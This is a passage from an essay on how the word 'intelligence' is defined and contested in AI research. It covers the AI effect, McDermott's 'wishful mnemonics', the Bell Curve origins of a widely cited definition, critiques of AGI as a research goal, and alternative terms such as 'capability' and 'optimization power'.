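In a written comment, one survey respondent called the notion of intelligence "deeply problematic, with origins in eugenics and racism", and found it abhorrent to rank people by it. The form offered no way to reject every criterion, so this person ticked some "under duress" and appears in the table as accepting them. Another respondent listed empathy and altruism as key elements of intelligence, which makes goodness part of the concept. Neither comment shows how common such views are. Another 86 people didn't finish the survey, and many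 of them stopped after the questions about their background. Højer and colleagues suspect that these people found it hard to say what they meant by intelligence, but some may have objected to the questions or lost interest.

### Taking the word back after a machine succeeds

"Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet," said the computer scientist Larry Tesler. He was describing the habit that Pamela McCorduck complained about.

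In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. After IBM's Deep Blue won a game against the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in February 1996, Hofstadter told *The New York Times*, "My God, I used to think chess required thought."

Withdrawing the word "intelligent" whenever a machine qualifies for it could be an attempt to protect human pride, since people may want to keep the compliment for themselves. Erik Santoro and Benoît Monin (2023) found some evidence of a similar motive in *The AI Effect*. People who had read about advances in AI rated distinctively human attributes, such as having a personality, as more essential to being human than did people who hadn't. However, the experiment didn't test whether people change their definition of intelligence.

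Hofstadter also had a good reason to change his mind. He had predicted that winning at chess would require abilities outside chess, and Deep Blue won without any. Withdrawing the word "intelligent" is more suspicious when critics never say in advance what a machine would have to do to qualify. Marcus and Brundage avoided this problem by writing down their ten tasks before any machine could do eight of them.

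Researchers don't always become stricter as machines improve. In a 2022 survey, language researchers were evenly split on whether a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In the later survey by Højer and colleagues, only 36% listed language understanding as something current models lack. The questions and respondents differed, so the comparison is weak evidence of a change, but it points in the opposite direction from Tesler's remark.

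### Naming programs after what they are supposed to do

Researchers can also call a program intelligent too soon. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised colleagues for what he called "wishful mnemonics". A mnemonic here is a name that helps a programmer remember what a piece of code does. Envisioning's online glossary lists UNDERSTAND, GOAL and BELIEVE as examples.

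McDermott complained that a programmer who calls the main part of a program UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to prove. McDermott suggested calling it G0034 and seeing whether the programmer could convince anyone that G0034 understood something. He applied the same rule to the General Problem Solver, a well-known program by Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw. He thought its name had caused needless excitement, and that "Local Feature-Guided Network Searcher" would have been better.

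The habit has survived. Højer and colleagues point out that OpenAI has described some of its models as "think[ing] before they answer". *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues, 2025) criticises a 2022 article that presented a model's ability to link objects with a wider visual context as evidence of "imagination". The ability may be real, but calling it imagination invites readers to credit the model with everything else that people do when they imagine.

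A descriptive name can still be useful. A customer can learn from the name "reasoning model" that the system works through intermediate steps before answering, which they could not learn from an arbitrary label like G0034. McDermott's rule allows descriptive names as long as researchers have evidence for them before using them.

To guard against unfairly withdrawing the word "intelligent", someone could ask judges how difficult a solved problem was without revealing whether a person or a machine solved it. The judges could not then call the solution trivial only because it came from a machine. They still would not learn how much intelligence the solver had, for the reasons Chollet gave.

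### A definition from the *Bell Curve* dispute

One definition of intelligence popular with AI researchers comes from a dispute about race. In *The Bell Curve* (1994), Richard Herrnstein and Charles Murray argued that intelligence strongly affects how Americans' lives turn out, and that genes might partly explain why average IQ scores differ between racial groups. The book caused a furious public argument. Linda Gottfredson, an educational psychologist at the University of Delaware, thought its critics were misleading the public about intelligence research. She drafted a 25-point statement that included the definition, and *The Wall Street Journal* published the statement on 13 December 1994.

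The statement first defines intelligence as "a very general mental capability" that involves abilities such as reasoning, planning, solving problems and learning quickly. It later claims that IQ tests measure this capability well and aren't biased against Black Americans. It says there is no definitive answer to why racial groups differ in average scores, but that genetics could be involved. Mainstream scientists now reject a genetic explanation for these differences.

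Gottfredson reprinted the statement in 1997, in *Mainstream Science on Intelligence*, and described how she collected the signatures. She sent 131 invitations and received 100 replies by the deadline. Fifty-two people signed. Of the 48 who declined, seven said the statement didn't represent the mainstream, 11 didn't know whether it did, and 30 gave other answers. Nobody she invited could revise the text. Donald Campbell, a former president of the American Psychological Association, recognised only ten of the signatories as experts on measurement. The Southern Poverty Law Center, a civil rights organisation, later reported that at least 20 had received money from the Pioneer Fund, a foundation that promoted eugenics.

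Thirteen years after the statement appeared, Legg and Hutter included its definition in their collection. They attributed it to a "common statement with 52 expert signatories" and didn't mention the dispute. In 2023, Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft used the same definition in the first version of *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*, where they argued that GPT-4 showed early signs of general intelligence. They described the signatories as 52 psychologists, although the group included an ecologist and an anthropologist.

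Rejecting the definition only because of where it came from would be a genetic fallacy. A chemist who gets an idea for a molecule's structure from a dream may still be right. Someone can consistently accept that intelligence involves reasoning and learning quickly while rejecting everything the statement says about race. The American Psychological Association set up its own task force in response to the same controversy. Its definition, which also appears in Legg and Hutter's collection, lists many of the same abilities.

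The definition's origin matters when someone cites the definition for its authority. Telling readers that 52 experts agreed gives them a reason to trust it, so they also need to know how the drafter chose those experts and how many others declined. The reply about the genetic fallacy doesn't help here, because the source is the reason offered for accepting the definition.

The signatories also took a side in a scientific dispute by calling intelligence *a* capability, which assumes a single latent trait. Thomson showed with dice that correlations between tests don't establish such a trait, and four of those who declined to sign disputed the concept of general intelligence itself. Legg and Hutter's own definition doesn't need this assumption, because an agent could achieve goals in many environments with one general ability or with thousands of separate ones. The sentence they quote from the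 statement doesn't mention goals or environments, so they could have left it out of their collection and still arrived at their definition.

### Rejecting the word or the goal

Some researchers would rather not use the word "intelligence" at all. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that "artificial intelligence" is a marketing term for a loose collection of technologies. They also connect the idea of a single measurable intelligence to the history of racism and eugenics. Bender has promoted the Italian technologist Stefano Quintarelli's joking proposal to replace "AI" with "Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences", or SALAMI, a name that makes it sound absurd to ask whether the technology will develop emotions.

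The joke shows how much the name contributes to the question, but "salami" is also biased because it makes any claim about a machine's mind sound ridiculous, whatever the evidence. McDermott's G0034 is fairer because it doesn't suggest an answer.

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres (2024) object to the goal of building AGI. They use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism. They think the values behind much of the drive towards AGI come from twentieth-century eugenics, and that racist, ableist and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build it. They believe the resulting systems harm marginalised people and concentrate power. Gebru's research institute, DAIR, summarises their argument on its page *The TESCREAL Bundle*.

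Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism", was president of Britain's Eugenics Society. But many people who want to build AGI reply that Huxley's views are not evidence of their own, and that Gebru and Torres commit the genetic fallacy. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh (2023) also object that the acronym leaves out left-wing traditions within several of these movements.

The charge of a genetic fallacy answers only the historical part of Gebru and Torres's argument. They also claim that the attitudes persist, which someone could test by comparing the opinions of AGI researchers with those of other engineers. Quotations from prominent figures don't show how common their views are among the people who build the systems.

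Gebru and Torres also have an objection that doesn't depend on ancestry. Engineers normally test a product under its standard operating conditions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues report Gebru and Torres's point that nobody can do this for a system advertised as able to learn and act in any environment. The objection also applies to the success definition. Legg and Hutter could reply that their formula is an ideal to approximate, but a company can't give that answer to a customer who wants to know when its product will fail.

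### Six traps

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, a group of 16 researchers, think the field should stop treating AGI as its main goal. They describe six traps that they believe talk of AGI makes worse:

| Trap | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Illusion of consensus | People use the same term for different goals | OpenAI's charter defines AGI by paid work, but its agreement with Microsoft reportedly required $100 billion in profits |
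| Supercharging bad science | Vague concepts make claims hard to test | Describing a visual skill as "imagination" |
| Presuming value-neutrality | Researchers present a choice of values as purely technical | Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence |
| Goal lottery | Luck or incentives decide which goals people pursue | Competing for the top score on a popular benchmark |
| Generality debt | A promise of generality postpones decisions about what a tool is for | Articles that praise generality without defining it |
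| Normalised exclusion | Affected people and other disciplines have no say | Companies with the most computing power set the field's goals |

They recommend stating goals more specifically, pursuing several goals at once and letting more people help choose them.

A clear definition would help with the first three traps, which depend heavily on words and definitions. The others could persist even if researchers used different words. Researchers would still chase high scores on a test with a plainer name, and small universities would still lack computing power. The authors say only that talk of AGI makes these problems worse, which is easier to defend than saying that it causes them.

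Supporters of AGI as a goal can answer that the field needs better definitions. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues concede that they can't rule out a version of the goal that avoids the traps they describe. But they doubt that better definitions would work, because people already expect so much of "intelligence" and "generality" that they may keep projecting hopes and fears onto the words, however carefully they are defined.

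If the field must have one overarching goal, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings. People disagree about what this means, as they do about Sternberg's common good, so this goal could also create an illusion of consensus. Its advantage is that everyone can see it involves values. Someone who claims that a product benefits people expects to be asked which people, but may not expect that question after claiming that the product is intelligent.

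### Evidence that the associations change behaviour

There is good evidence that moral associations affect whether and how some people use the word and related terms. When Gottfredson asked experts why they wouldn't sign her statement, four who agreed with it said they feared for their position or funding. Another four mostly agreed but didn't want to be drawn into the controversy or appear to associate with other signatories. These were only eight people, and Gottfredson had an interest in showing that scholars were afraid to speak, but they gave these reasons themselves.

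In the 1990s, the College Board renamed the Scholastic Aptitude Test the Scholastic Assessment Test because "aptitude" suggested something inborn that effort couldn't change. Myers and Everett's experiments are the best evidence about how readers respond to the word.

The word's effect on AI research itself is much less certain. Blili-Hamelin and colleagues say, without giving measurements, that developers benefit from the positive connotations of "intelligence". This is plausible, because companies use the word in advertising. Nobody has shown that the word's history leads researchers to build different systems, or that they would choose different goals if the field had another name.

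Researchers could test part of this by sending several hundred reviewers the same research proposal, describing the system as "more intelligent" in half the copies and as "able to complete more of these tasks" in the rest. If reviewers gave more money to the first version, or worried less about the system's safety, the wording would be the cause.

### Other words for the same thing

**Capability** is the most common substitute. It describes what a system can do without implying that the system thinks or has a single trait behind its successes. It is also less flattering, since AI companies' safety policies routinely discuss "dangerous capabilities". But companies still use the word as some praise when they announce their "most capable model", and Højer and colleagues even include "capabilities" in a list of terms that may encourage people to see machines as human. Someone also still has to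 choose which tasks count, as with "generality", the term Dhar and colleagues prefer.

**Optimization power** comes from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, who proposed a way to measure it in a 2008 blog post. List all the possible outcomes, rank them by how much the agent prefers them, and find the fraction that are at least as good as the outcome it achieved:

optimization power = −log₂(fraction of outcomes at least as good)

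Suppose an agent wants to turn on ten lamps, each with its own switch. Only one of the 2^10, or 1,024, ways to set the switches turns on every lamp. An agent that finds that setting has 10 bits of optimization power. Optimization power doesn't imply consciousness, scholarship or merit, and Yudkowsky applies the idea to natural selection, which has no mind.

But the number of bits depends on how one counts outcomes. If an outcome is the number of lamps that are on, there are only 11 possibilities, from none to ten, and the same agent has log₂ 11, or about 3.5 bits. This is a smaller version of the reference machine problem. Yudkowsky also didn't mean to abandon the word "intelligence". He defined it as efficient optimization across many domains, so he still needed a way to decide which domains count and how to compare them.

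Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, prefers the term **powerful AI**. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he complained that "AGI" had gathered too much hype and baggage from science fiction. "Powerful" is a useful correction because it draws attention to what a system could do to the world, and people readily accept that something powerful can be bad. But his description of powerful AI begins with its "pure intelligence", which he explains as being smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, and he summarises the idea as "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". His definition therefore still compares a machine with the people society most admires for their minds.

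The term **cognitive ability** has replaced "intelligence" in many schools. British secondary schools often give new pupils the Cognitive Abilities Test, which has sections on words, numbers, shapes and spatial reasoning. Schools use the results to set targets and identify pupils who may need help. The name avoids suggesting that the test judges a child's whole mind, and the separate sections can show that a child who struggles with words is good with shapes.

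The test developed from the American Lorge–Thorndike Intelligence Tests, and the British version still reports scores on the same scale as an IQ test. Deary, Strand and colleagues used its results to predict examination grades in an article titled *Intelligence and educational achievement*.

Renaming the test doesn't end the old controversy either. Herrnstein and Murray wrote in *The Bell Curve* that they would use "cognitive ability" as often as possible because "intelligence" had too much emotional and political baggage. Legg and Hutter's collection lists "cognitive ability" as their definition of intelligence. Readers objected to the book's claims about race and inheritance anyway, because the claims were the same under either name. A school that wants to avoid judging a child by a single score has to change how it uses the score, for example by testing again later and moving the child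 to another class if the first result was misleading.
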